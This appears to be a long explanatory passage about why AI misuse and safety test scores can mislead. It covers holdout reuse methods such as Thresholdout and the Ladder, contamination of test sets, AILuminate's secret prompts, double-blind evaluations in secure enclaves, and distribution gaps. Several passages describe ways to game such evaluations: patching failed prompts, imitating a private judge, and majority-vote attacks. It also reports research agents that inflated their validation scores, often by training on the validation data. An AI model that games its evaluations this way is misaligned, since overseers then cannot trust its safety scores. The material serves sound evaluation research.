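Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout that lets a developer reuse a holdout set many times. The developer can do anything with the training set but has access to the holdout set only through the algorithm. Applied to error rates, it works as follows:

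1. Choose a tolerance T, such as four percentage points, and a budget of B corrections.
2. For each system that the developer submits, compute the error rate on the training set and on the holdout set.
3. If the two rates differ by no more than T plus some random noise, report the training rate.
4. Otherwise, report the holdout rate with random noise added, reduce the budget by one, and draw new noise for the threshold.
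5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

When a system does about equally well on both sets, the developer learns only that the two rates are close. The noise limits how much any single holdout example can affect the answers, a property called differential privacy. Computer scientists first developed it to protect people whose records are in a database. It holds under repeated use, even when one answer influences the next question.

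Dwork and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss. A simulated analyst looked for attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then combined the strongest into a classifier. With 500 attributes, the classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new data. The holdout set did not reveal the overfitting because the analyst had already used it to choose the attributes.

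When the analyst had to use Thresholdout with a tolerance of four points, the classifier no longer overfitted to the holdout set, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about four points. In a second experiment, 20 of the attributes had a weak but real connection to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

In theory, Thresholdout can answer exponentially many questions in n, provided the number of corrections grows more slowly than n². But at the scale of a misuse test, the guarantee requires a very large holdout set. For a developer to test 100 versions with ten corrections and have every answer within five points of the truth, with 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 55 million holdout examples, compared with about 1,700 for 100 versions fixed in advance. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment than the proof requires, and note that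 they do not intend the proof's values for direct use.

After refusal training, a model may refuse almost every harmful request from its training set and still fail to refuse 5% of new ones. The two rates then differ by more than four points at nearly every test, so the budget soon runs out. The theorem allows any other estimate in place of the training rate, so a developer could use the rate on a separate validation set from the same source.

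### The Ladder and fresh test sets

Blum and Hardt made the problem easier by requiring an accurate figure only for the best submission so far, which is all a competition leaderboard needs. Their algorithm, the Ladder, reports a new error rate only if it is lower than the best reported rate by more than a fixed step, and it rounds the new rate to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old figure.

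If the step is one percentage point and the best reported failure rate is 6%, a version that fails on 5.4% of prompts gets the answer 6%, and one that fails on 4.8% gets 5%. If the next version fails on 9%, the answer is still 5%.

An error rate can't fall below zero, so it can fall by a full step only a limited number of times. The history of answers, which consists of the moments when the figure changed and the new values, is therefore short. A union bound over all possible histories gives an error that scales roughly as (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which depends on the number of submissions, k, only through its logarithm.

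The boosting attack gains little against the Ladder because the attacker learns something only when a classifier sets a new record, and each record is harder to beat than the last. Among k random classifiers, only about log k set records. Blum and Hardt confirmed this in a simulation with 4,000 labels, where ordinary score reporting became badly biased but the Ladder did not. Their version of the Ladder set its own step size from the chance variation in the difference between two submissions. They also reran it on 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, and the rankings hardly changed.

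A safety team that adopted the Ladder would lose useful information. In the example above, the team would not learn that its latest change had raised the violation rate to 9%, or that an earlier one had probably helped slightly. The formal guarantee is also weak for small test sets. With 1,000 prompts and 100 submissions, the bound for the original Ladder is about 33 points even with the best choice of step.

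Limiting the number of tests makes the guarantee more useful. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) analyse a Ladder that reports only "improved" or "not improved". They allow at most 50 submissions and seven improvements. With 5,000 examples, the error for the seventh submission marked "improved" is at most 4.7 points, with 95% confidence that the bounds for all seven hold together. The same formula gives 10.5 points with 1,000 examples.

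These guarantees assume that one Ladder records every submission. If several teams at a company each have their own Ladder, they can pool what they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) analyzes competitions in which one participant holds several accounts and, for yes/no classification, derives a sample requirement proportional to the number of accounts.

Developers can avoid the problem by collecting a new test set for every version, but this requires many more examples. Hubis, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter*, give formulas for the number needed. For a margin of error of five percentage points and 95% confidence, testing one system once takes about 740 examples, and 20 systems fixed in advance can share a test set of about 1,340. If the developer designs each of 20 versions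 after seeing the previous one's score and uses fresh examples every time, the total is about 26,700.

As a compromise, their own system, ease.ml/meter, lets developers read every example in the validation set but none in the test set. Developers see only one of five coarse signals showing how much the results on the two sets differ. The system prompts developers for a new test set when it can no longer guarantee results from the old one. Hubis and colleagues found that this can take a tenth as many test examples as using a new test set each time.

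### What competitions and rebuilt test sets showed

By 2015, researchers had reused some popular test sets for years, almost always with exact scores and no protection of this kind. Theory suggested that these test sets should have become unreliable long before then. In 2019, two large studies checked whether they had.

Benjamin Recht and three colleagues built new test sets for two image recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Models must sort photographs into 1,000 classes on ImageNet and small pictures into ten classes on CIFAR-10. The researchers followed the original procedures for collecting and labelling images as closely as they could, then ran existing models on the new images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that accuracy fell by 11% to 14% on ImageNet and by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10.

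However, the models' ranking hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, the later, higher-scoring models should have lost the most accuracy on the new ones, because their designers had seen the most earlier results. Recht's group concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptive reuse had not caused the drop.

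This is useful for deciding which of two models is better, but less useful to a developer who needs to know how often a system fails. An error rate can be off by more than ten percentage points even when researchers try to reproduce the source of the test data.

The second study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, examined 120 competitions on Kaggle, a platform where organisations publish datasets and contestants compete to make the best predictions. Contestants submit predictions for a whole test set, which Kaggle has secretly split at random into a public and a private part. They see their public score throughout the competition and can adapt to it, but the private score determines the final ranking. The difference between the two scores therefore measures the effect of adaptation.

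Each competition had at least 1,000 submissions, and the largest had over 35,000. Even so, the public and private scores nearly always agreed closely. The top submissions in some competitions showed signs of mild overfitting, typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had clearly larger differences. One was not split properly at random. Three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 examples. The fifth had about 4,000 examples, but they were brain recordings from seven people, so the effective sample was far smaller, as with the 50 requests reworded 20 times each in the first section. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against adaptive overfitting, and few sets of handwritten harmful requests are that large.

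The Kaggle results are limited evidence about misuse tests for two further reasons. A gap of one point matters little when a classifier is wrong a quarter of the time, but a lot when a developer reports a violation rate of 0.5%. The public and private examples were also random parts of one pool, so comparing them cannot detect errors caused by a change of distribution. Roelofs and colleagues put such changes outside the scope of their study, although they suspect these may be a more pressing problem than reuse.

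### Similar models and many classes

Several explanations for this resilience don't rely on luck. Blum and Hardt had already proposed one in 2015. Researchers who pay attention to a score only when it is clearly better than the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule.

Mania and colleagues add that the models people test tend to get the same examples right and wrong. If two models with error rates μ₁ and μ₂ made their mistakes independently, they would both be right or both be wrong on a share μ₁μ₂ + (1 − μ₁)(1 − μ₂) of the examples. For pairs of 66 ImageNet models, that formula gives an average of 62%, but the actual average was 85%. When models fail on the same images, a test set that overstates one model's accuracy tends to overstate the others' too, so testing many models gives fewer chances to find one that scores well by luck than the number of models suggests.

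Accounting for the similarity between models also narrows the error margins for models fixed in advance. For models that are 75.6% accurate and ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the ordinary union bound allows testing 257,397 models with 95% confidence that every measured accuracy is within one percentage point of the true accuracy. Accounting for similarity allows about four times as many.

Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, show that reusing a test set also causes less overfitting when there are more classes. Learning that an answer is wrong reveals the correct label if there are two classes, but rules out only one label if there are 1,000. They prove that for m classes, n test examples and a moderate number of queries k, an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the labels can produce a bias of at most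 about √(k/(mn)), up to logarithmic factors. The attacker therefore needs roughly at least m/2 times as many queries as with two classes to produce the same bias. Their best practical attack on ImageNet raised the score by about 3% with 5,000 queries.

A test that records only whether a model complied or refused has two outcomes, so it lacks the protection that many classes provide. If every request in the test is harmful, refusing is always correct, so there are no hidden labels to discover. The majority vote is more relevant to tests that mix harmful and harmless prompts, as tests of misuse detectors do.

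A real detector would already be sure about most of those prompts, but its developer could still lower the measured error rate by targeting the rest. In one of their attacks, Feldman and colleagues targeted only the images on which a good model had low confidence. Suppose a detector gets 900 of 1,000 prompts right with high confidence and can only guess at the other 100, so that its error rate is 5%. Its developer submits 100 versions that are identical except for random answers to the uncertain prompts, flips those answers in the versions that scored below average, and takes a majority vote across all 100. The vote would get about 79 of the 100 uncertain prompts right. The measured error rate would fall to about 2.1%, while the true rate would still be 5%.

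Similarity between models probably gives misuse tests more protection against overfitting, at least when developers see only scores, because successive versions of a model with slightly different training or instructions tend to fail on many of the same prompts. The protection is much weaker if the developer can read the failures and write a rule for each. If a model failed on 50 of 1,000 test prompts and the developer added a filter that blocked exactly those 50, the new version would agree with the old one on the other 950, making the two more alike than the average pair of ImageNet models. But the measured violation rate would fall from 5% to zero with no improvement on new prompts.

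### Language models, research agents and tests with many scores

More recent experiments include language tasks. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect of breaking the usual rule and choosing settings by test score. They trained 36,000 models for two image tasks and three language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence paraphrases another. In each run they trained 30 models with randomly chosen settings, picked one by validation score and one by test score, and compared the test scores of the two.

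The model picked by test score had a real but usually small advantage. On the image tasks, both methods picked the same model in more than 40% of runs. Tuning all the model types on the test set hardly changed their rankings. On the paraphrase task, the two methods agreed in only about 13% of runs, and for four of the eight model types the average advantage was slightly larger than the normal variation between runs. The paraphrase task is the most similar to misuse detection because it has two possible answers and a small test set, but the experiment can't show which of these caused the difference.

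Fregonara and colleagues chose all 30 settings before seeing any scores, so their experiment had no feedback loop. Bertran and colleagues studied such a loop by giving AI research agents based on Anthropic's Claude eight machine learning tasks, including training a reward model on people's preferences between chatbot replies. In each task, an agent wrote training code, received a validation score and revised the code, for up to several hundred rounds. The researchers kept a separate holdout set that the agent never used.

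Scores on the two sets stayed close in all eight tasks. When the agents received only the one-bit answer instead of exact scores, their final models did as well or slightly better on the holdout set. Bertran and colleagues think this is because successful strategies are simple. To test this, they had another model summarise each strategy in 32 tokens, about one sentence, which can carry very little information about individual validation examples. They then gave the summary to a new agent with no access to the validation set. The new agent matched or came within 5% of the original's performance in 38 of 41 cases.

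When the researchers instead let agents see the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result in 38 of 102 checkpoints, often because the agent had trained on the validation data. The gains disappeared when a new agent worked from a short summary. A developer who reads failed test prompts and patches them one at a time has the same kind of access, even if they only want to make the product safer. The validation sets in the score-only experiments were also larger than most misuse tests, with at least 5,000 examples each.

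Misuse tests also differ from most competitions in that developers look at many scores at once, such as one for each of the 16 policy areas in Anthropic's single-request test. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that such breakdowns can remove the protection that comes from reacting only to new best scores.

Suppose three successive versions of a model have violation rates of 10% on weapons requests and 90% on fraud requests, then 40% on both, then 90% on weapons and 10% on fraud. If both subjects have equal weight, the second version improves on the first, and the third does not improve on the second. For someone who cares mainly about fraud, the third is the best so far. With more subjects, many more versions can be the best so far under some weighting, and each new best result gives the developer information about the test set.

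Allouah and Duchi prove that for a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with log k, as it does for a single score. If the number of criteria also grows in proportion to log k, the test set must grow on the order of √k, as it does when a developer can ask for an accurate score for every submission. For this result, they assume that users may weight the criteria in any way and that the developer behaves in the worst possible way.

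They also ran an attack on past results from four language model benchmarks. Each submission was a router, a rule that sends each question at random to one of two existing models. After 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, the attacker combined the promising routers by majority vote. In one condition, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's score on each task only if no earlier submission had matched or beaten that router on every task.

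With overall scores, the final router ranked first on the reused questions in 48.5% of trials, averaged over the four benchmarks. With separate task scores, it did so in 95.2% of trials. It did not rank first on the held-out questions in any trial.

A company would not realistically improve its safeguards by trying tens of thousands of random routers, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this problem. But Kaggle and ImageNet earned their good record in contests with one main score, so that record is weaker evidence about a test that developers use to repair 16 policy areas one by one.

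## Keeping test prompts secret from developers

The guarantees in the previous section apply to developers who see scores but not prompts. They no longer hold if test prompts get into the training data (contamination), because the prompts are then no longer fresh. Keeping prompts secret can restore freshness, but it doesn't improve match, because hiding a prompt doesn't change which source it came from.

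### How prompts leak

Many prompts leak because researchers publish them. A benchmark is more useful when other people can run it, so its makers put it online, where AI companies collect nearly all the text they can find for training. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) calls contamination under these conditions "nearly inevitable". Benchmark makers can add a unique string to their files so that companies can filter the files out, but someone who copies the questions to another page may omit the string.

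*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a simple check for leaked test questions. In one question from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Jerica is twice Louis' age. If a model is given only "Jerica is" and completes the sentence exactly, it was very probably trained on the question.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) applied a stricter check to four base models, language models that have completed only the first phase of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and reference answer when neither was in its input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and copied a spelling mistake from one of them. When the researchers marked all leaked items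 wrong, the model's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four. The drop probably overstates how much the detected leaks raised its score, since the model might have solved some of those items anyway.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small language models on text that included between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test with 5,000 competition maths problems. Up to ten copies barely changed the share of correct answers, but around 100 copies raised it close to the maximum. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but training on more fresh text reduced the gain. The largest model had only 344 million parameters, so it is uncertain how many copies would matter for a commercial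 model.

All these tests have answers that a model can memorise. A harmful request on a web page rarely has a refusal next to it, so a model trained on the page doesn't learn to refuse. Contamination is therefore a risk for misuse tests mainly later in training, when developers train on harmful requests paired with good refusals.

An evaluator who tests a hosted model through its API has to send the full text of every prompt to the company that owns the model. Companies monitor their traffic for abuse, and the requests they flag in their logs are obvious material for refusal training. A contract can forbid the company to keep or use the prompts, but the evaluator has to trust that nobody breaks it by accident. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs the AILuminate safety benchmark, has agreements with providers so that thousands of harmful prompts don't set off their abuse detection (MLCommons,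 2026). These agreements presumably also let a provider tell which traffic is the test.

Scores can leak information too. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) gives the example of Chatbot Arena, where users ask their own questions and vote on the answers of two anonymous models. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest. Meta could not have trained on questions that users had yet to ask, but the winner's score would still be partly due to luck, as would the best score among 20 equally good system prompts. Even when prompts are secret, evaluators therefore still need to limit what scores reveal, using methods such as Thresholdout and the Ladder.

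### AILuminate's practice and official sets

AILuminate tests chatbots on single requests in 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, self-harm and defamation. According to *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), three main suppliers wrote the prompts, and MLCommons drew a practice set and an official set at random from the same pool. Each set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per category. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks outright for something harmful, and others imitate a user who knows a little about safety training and adds a misleading pretext, such as being an AI safety researcher.

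MLCommons has published 1,200 of the practice prompts and gives out the rest on request. It keeps the official set confidential. The models in the first results had no advance knowledge of the test prompts and no access to the judge, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). Developers can choose between four tests:

| Test | Prompts | Judge | Publishable result |
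|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 published practice prompts | Open model, such as Llama Guard | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 practice prompts | Open model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 practice prompts | MLCommons' private judge | No |
| Official | 12,000 confidential prompts | MLCommons' private judge | Yes |

The private judge is a group of language models whose verdicts MLCommons combines by an undisclosed rule. Ghosh and colleagues explain that a developer who had the judge could block every response it flagged and get a perfect score with a system that was still unsafe, which hiding the prompts would not prevent.

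The judge is also the largest source of error that Ghosh and colleagues observed. They designed it to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many acceptable responses. The top grade, "Excellent", requires a violation rate of at most 0.1%, or 12 violations in 12,000 responses. A judge that wrongly flagged one acceptable response in 1,000 would reach that limit even if the system committed no violations. The other four grades compare a system with a reference built from two small open models. The same judge scores the reference, so much of this error cancels out.

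In spring 2025, MLCommons' *Technical Users*, a guide for developers, described the online practice test as using a random subset of about 50% of the full prompt set. This subset is probably the practice set, because the guide's table gives the online test 12,000 prompts under the practice licence and marks only the official prompts as confidential. A random half of all 24,000 prompts would include about 6,000 official ones, which every developer who practised online would receive. In June 2026, MLCommons still listed 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 private ones.

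On that reading, developers don't see any official prompts through the online test, but they do see how the private judge scores their system. They can learn little about the judge from an overall score. If they also received a verdict on each response, they could train a model to imitate the judge and use it as a filter, which MLCommons wants to prevent.

MLCommons describes the two sets as "designed to be statistically equivalent". The random draw justifies this description for a system that nobody has tuned on the practice set. For other systems, the gap between the two scores is a test for overfitting, as it is between public and private scores on Kaggle. If a model's true violation rate is 5% on both sets and the prompts are independent, the measured rates will differ by more than about 0.55 percentage points only one time in 20. If a model's rate is 2% on the practice set and 5% on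 the official set, the gap is almost certainly due in part to overfitting to the practice prompts. A small gap is harder to interpret because MLCommons trained parts of the judge on responses to practice prompts, so the judge may be more accurate on that set.

The comparison also assumes that neither set contains close copies of prompts in the other. MLCommons let suppliers write several variants of one original request, as long as they were not essentially the same prompt. If MLCommons drew prompts individually, a request with four variants would have had a 7 in 8 chance of appearing in both sets. A model that had learned the practice variants could then do well on the official ones, and the gap would understate the overfitting. Grouped folds solve this problem in cross-validation, and MLCommons could group its prompts the same way because it required suppliers to submit the templates behind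 their variants.

### Reserve prompts and rotation

MLCommons also holds reserve prompts, which it can rotate into the official set or use to check for leaks. If a model does much better on official prompts that have been in use for a year than on reserve prompts of the same kind, its developer has probably overfitted to the old ones, either by training on them or by adjusting the model in response to its scores.

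Few benchmarks have such a supply. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* scores 26 benchmarks on their resistance to different kinds of failure. The median longevity score is 5 out of 100, while AILuminate scored 75. MLCommons calls this assessment independent, although Sean McGregor worked on both it and AILuminate.

In 2026 MLCommons began to build a system for deciding when to replace prompts. The criteria include whether a prompt still separates better models from worse ones, and the system rebalances the set so that every hazard category keeps its share. Replacing prompts this way changes what the score estimates. Suppose a model has a violation rate of 5%, and MLCommons replaces the 10% of prompts that every model refuses. If the new prompts are as hard as the remaining ones, the rate rises to about 5.6% with no change in the model. Violation rates from before and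 after a replacement are therefore not directly comparable, but grades relative to a reference system can be if MLCommons retests that system on the new set.

Rotation also needs many new prompts, which MLCommons plans to get from hired specialists, volunteers at member organisations and approved members of the public. Using more authors should make the wording more varied, but it also means that more people will have seen secret prompts, and some of them may work for companies whose models MLCommons tests.

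### The double-blind evaluation

A reserve prompt loses much of its value the first time an evaluator sends it to a hosted model, because the model's owner can then keep a copy. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but AI companies guard their models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) at least as carefully as evaluators guard their prompts. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark.

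On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced two evaluations in which neither the developer nor the tester had to reveal its secrets to the other. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on AILuminate reserve prompts that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

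Both tests took place in a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the owner of the data centre can't read it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, in *Attestable Audits*, had already built a prototype for running safety benchmarks in such hardware. A 2024 trial by Anthropic, the UK's AI safety institute and the nonprofit OpenMined had used only public material, namely the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. In the 2026 design, the procedure is as follows:

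1. One party starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privilege.
2. Each party asks the enclave for a signed record of the software it is running and compares this with what it expects.
3. The model's owner uploads the weights and the code that runs them. The evaluator uploads the prompts and any code for analysing the responses.
4. Each party reviews the other's code, in which the other may have blacked out secret parts, and approves it.
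5. The enclave runs the model on the prompts and releases the results to whichever party they agreed on beforehand.

A reviewer can approve blacked-out code because the software checks that the code calls only functions from an agreed list. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so the hidden code can use the prompts without passing them on.

AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and graded them itself. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. If that protection worked, the reserve prompts are as secret as they were before the test, and AVERI could use them to test another model.

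The cryptographic evidence is the signed record in step 2. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone verify the chip's signature. The record contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of each layer of software, from the operating system up to the evaluation program. If the signature is valid and the hashes match those of the expected software, the record shows that a genuine chip is running exactly that software. To know that the software keeps the prompts secret, someone also has to read its source code, rebuild it and get the same hashes.

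Trask and colleagues report that the pilot did not fully meet this standard. Replacing all of Google's proprietary code with open-source components would have taken too much engineering work, so the parties could not inspect or restrict all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders can't reproduce individual builds of the operating system, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the record.

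These gaps matter because Google had several roles. Enclave protection assumes that the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer won't collude, and here the cloud provider also owned the model. The evidence makes it much harder for Google to obtain the prompts by accident, such as through a log file, than it would be in an ordinary API test, but an evaluator still has to trust Google. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) make the stronger claim that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

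The signed record also covers software, and Google supplied the weights separately. The record alone does not show that these were the weights customers use, or that customers would get the same filters and system prompt. An evaluator who wants the public product's violation rate needs further evidence on these points.

The technical report's main finding is that the procedure works with a commercial model and a confidential benchmark. It does not give a violation rate for Gemini. Trask and colleagues estimated the computing overhead at less than 5%, based on earlier tests of the hardware, and found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. The model fitted on one graphics processor, but larger models will need enclaves that span many.

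AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and small-scale measurements, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). An enclave can't stop a developer from tuning the next version to such a report, so the evaluator has to limit what it tells the developer or use new prompts next time.

### Private prompts with a public design

Truong and colleagues separate a benchmark's content from its design. The content includes the prompts, the answer keys and the rules that turn responses into a score. The design covers what the benchmark should measure and the evidence that its scores measure it. They argue that the content should be private, to prevent gaming, and the design public, so that others can judge what a score means.

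Truong and colleagues model their approach on the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. They think AI tests need stricter secrecy, because students remember little of an exam, while each API call gives the model's owner a complete copy of a question.

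Economic models of incentives can support either secrecy or openness. In one, an assessor hides how much each of several measures counts towards a reward, which makes people spread their effort over all of them. This can work better than any open scheme if the people being assessed are risk-averse and know better than the assessor which measures are easy for them. In other models, openness works better, particularly when the effort people put into raising their score also makes them better at the real task.

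AILuminate shows why a public design is useful. Its rules count advice on elections, health, law or money as a violation if it has no disclaimer, even when the advice is correct. For example, a chatbot breaks the rules if it correctly says when and where to vote but adds no disclaimer. Readers who know this can judge how much a violation rate in that category matters, which they couldn't do from the score alone.

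Outsiders can't check individual prompts if only the test's design is public. Some prompts may be ambiguous, unrealistic or in the wrong category, and researchers need to read the prompts a model failed on to tell whether the model or the test was at fault. Some people would therefore publish every prompt and deal with contamination by constantly adding new ones. Others consider reproducibility less important than a score that memorisation can't inflate. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* proposes publishing test data in a form that researchers can use to evaluate models but that models can't learn from.

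Publishing a sample of the prompts answers part of the objection. If AILuminate's 1,200 public prompts are a random sample of the pool, and reviewers find that 5% of them are faulty, then the share of faulty prompts in the confidential set is probably between about 4% and 6%. Reviewers can estimate this without seeing any confidential prompts. Outsiders can't measure the judge's errors in the same way.

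Private prompts also give power to whoever holds them. Truong and colleagues discuss Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and ranks their models on its private SEAL leaderboards. If the data it sells resemble its test questions, its customers gain an advantage, intended or not. One of AILuminate's three chairs at launch worked for Google, and its main authors included employees of NVIDIA and Meta. MLCommons limits the risk by having suppliers sign non-disclosure agreements and not sharing the prompts broadly with its working groups.

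AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and took no payment for the Gemini test, though it accepts free use of their models. MINT Research reports that AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, has suggested that companies could pay for their own audits if they had no say in who carried them out. That would weaken an auditor's incentive to please the company, but it would not help outsiders judge whether the prompts were any good.

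### What a developer can do without the official prompts

A developer can tune a system for a good AILuminate score without seeing the official prompts, because the hazard categories, the definition of a violation and the two types of user are public, and the practice prompts come from the same pool as the official ones. MLCommons discourages training directly on the public sample, but its guide recommends using the offline practice test to adjust a system to the benchmark repeatedly. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this kind of optimisation "benchmaxxing" and distinguishes it from a leak, because no test item enters the training data.

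Suppose such practice lowers a model's violation rate on practice prompts from 5% to 1%, partly because the model learns to recognise how three suppliers phrase harmful requests. The official test and a double-blind test on reserve prompts from the same suppliers will also give rates of about 1%, which is correct for that pool. The model could still fail on 5% of the harmful requests that other people write.

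## New prompts from a distribution developers have tuned to

A secret test such as AILuminate's can still mislead if developers have tuned to the pool its prompts come from. Secrecy and larger test sets don't fix this, because they reduce a different part of the error.

### Two parts of the error

Let R_use be a system's true violation rate on the use distribution, R_test its true rate on the test distribution, and R̂ the rate measured on n test prompts. Then

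R_use − R̂ = (R_use − R_test) + (R_test − R̂)

The first bracket is the distribution gap and the second is the sampling error. Larger samples reduce the sampling error, and fresh prompts keep it unbiased.

The first bracket depends on the system and the two distributions, not on how many prompts there are or whether they are secret. Tuning the system can therefore change it even if the prompts stay the same. If tuning lowers R_test by more than it lowers R_use, the difference between them grows.

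*The Benchmarking Epistemology* makes a similar distinction using terms from psychological testing. A test has internal validity if its measured error rate supports an inference to the true rate on the same distribution. It can have internal validity and still lack external validity, which requires the result to hold up under relevant variations of the test.

### A worked example

Suppose a model complies with 20% of harmful requests in every family. Its developer has a test that covers some families, such as direct questions and simple role-play, and tunes the model on other prompts from the same source. The model then complies with 1% of harmful requests in the covered families and 18% in the rest. After release, 30% of harmful requests belong to families that the test doesn't cover.

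| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate, covered families (70% of misuse) | 20% | 1% |
| Violation rate, other families (30% of misuse) | 20% | 18% |
| True rate in use | 20% | 6.1% |
| Expected score on the test | 20% | 1% |
| Distribution gap | 0 points | 5.1 points |

The true rate after tuning is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 18%, or 6.1%. An outside evaluator draws 10,000 prompts that no developer has seen from the covered families. The model violates the rules on about 100 of them, so the evaluator publishes a rate of 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. With a million prompts the margin would be 0.02 points, but the estimate would still be 1%.

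Tuning cut the true violation rate by more than two thirds, which helped the public, but it also made the estimate misleading. Before tuning, a test with 1,000 prompts would have given an estimate of about 20%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points around the true rate. The test after tuning has ten times as many prompts, but its estimate is off by 5.1 points. A developer who had decided to release the model only if the violation rate was below 2% would release it based on this estimate, even though the true rate is above 2%.

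The size of the error depends on w, the share of misuse that falls outside the test. The true rate is 1% + 17w percentage points, which is 1.85% when w is 5% and 9.5% when w is 50%. The test score is 1% whatever w is, so it can't be used to estimate w.

### Limiting the gap with total variation distance

One possible repair is to calculate how large the gap could be. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one set of prompts. Because a violation counts as 1 and an acceptable response as 0, the gap can't exceed this distance:

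|R_use − R_test| ≤ TV

In the example, the uncovered families make up 30% of harmful requests in use and none of those in the test. If the covered requests have the same distribution in both, the distance is 0.30 and the gap could be as large as 30 points. With a test score of 1%, the upper limit is 31%, while the model's true rate is 6.1%.

The limit is high because it has to hold for every possible system, including one that refuses all the covered requests and complies with all the others. The limit was also 30 points before tuning, when the gap was zero, because the distance depends only on the prompts and doesn't change when the developer changes the model.

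The distance is also hard to measure. A developer with some real requests could train a classifier to tell them from test prompts. If new prompts come equally from the two sources and the classifier labels a fraction a of them correctly, the distance is at least 2a − 1. The best possible classifier in the example would be right 65% of the time, which gives exactly 0.30, but a weaker one would give a smaller figure. A developer can use this method to prove that the two distributions differ, but not that they are close, which they would need to do to show that the gap is small.

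### Reweighting the test prompts

Importance weighting corrects the estimate itself. Each test prompt x gets a weight equal to its probability in use divided by its probability in the test:

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_test(x)

The true rate in use is the average of w(x)·Z(x) over the test distribution, where Z is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. With n test prompts, the estimate is

(w(x₁)Z₁ + w(x₂)Z₂ + … + w(xₙ)Zₙ) / n

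Suppose the evaluator's 10,000 prompts had included 1,000 from the other families, and the evaluator knew that these families make up 30% of misuse:

| Families | Test prompts | Share of test | Share of use | Weight | Violations | Weighted violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by tuning | 9,000 | 90% | 70% | 0.78 | 90 | 70 |
| Other | 1,000 | 10% | 30% | 3 | 180 | 540 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100% | 100% | | 270 | 610 |

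The unweighted rate is 2.7%. The weighted rate is 6.1%, which is correct. The weighted rate has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for 10,000 prompts drawn directly from the use distribution, because it depends heavily on the 1,000 prompts with large weights.

The method becomes unreliable when a kind of misuse is rare in the test. If only ten of the 10,000 prompts came from the other families, each of those ten would have a weight of 300, and each violation among them would add three percentage points to the estimate. In about one test in seven, the model would refuse all ten by chance, and the estimate would be about 0.7%.

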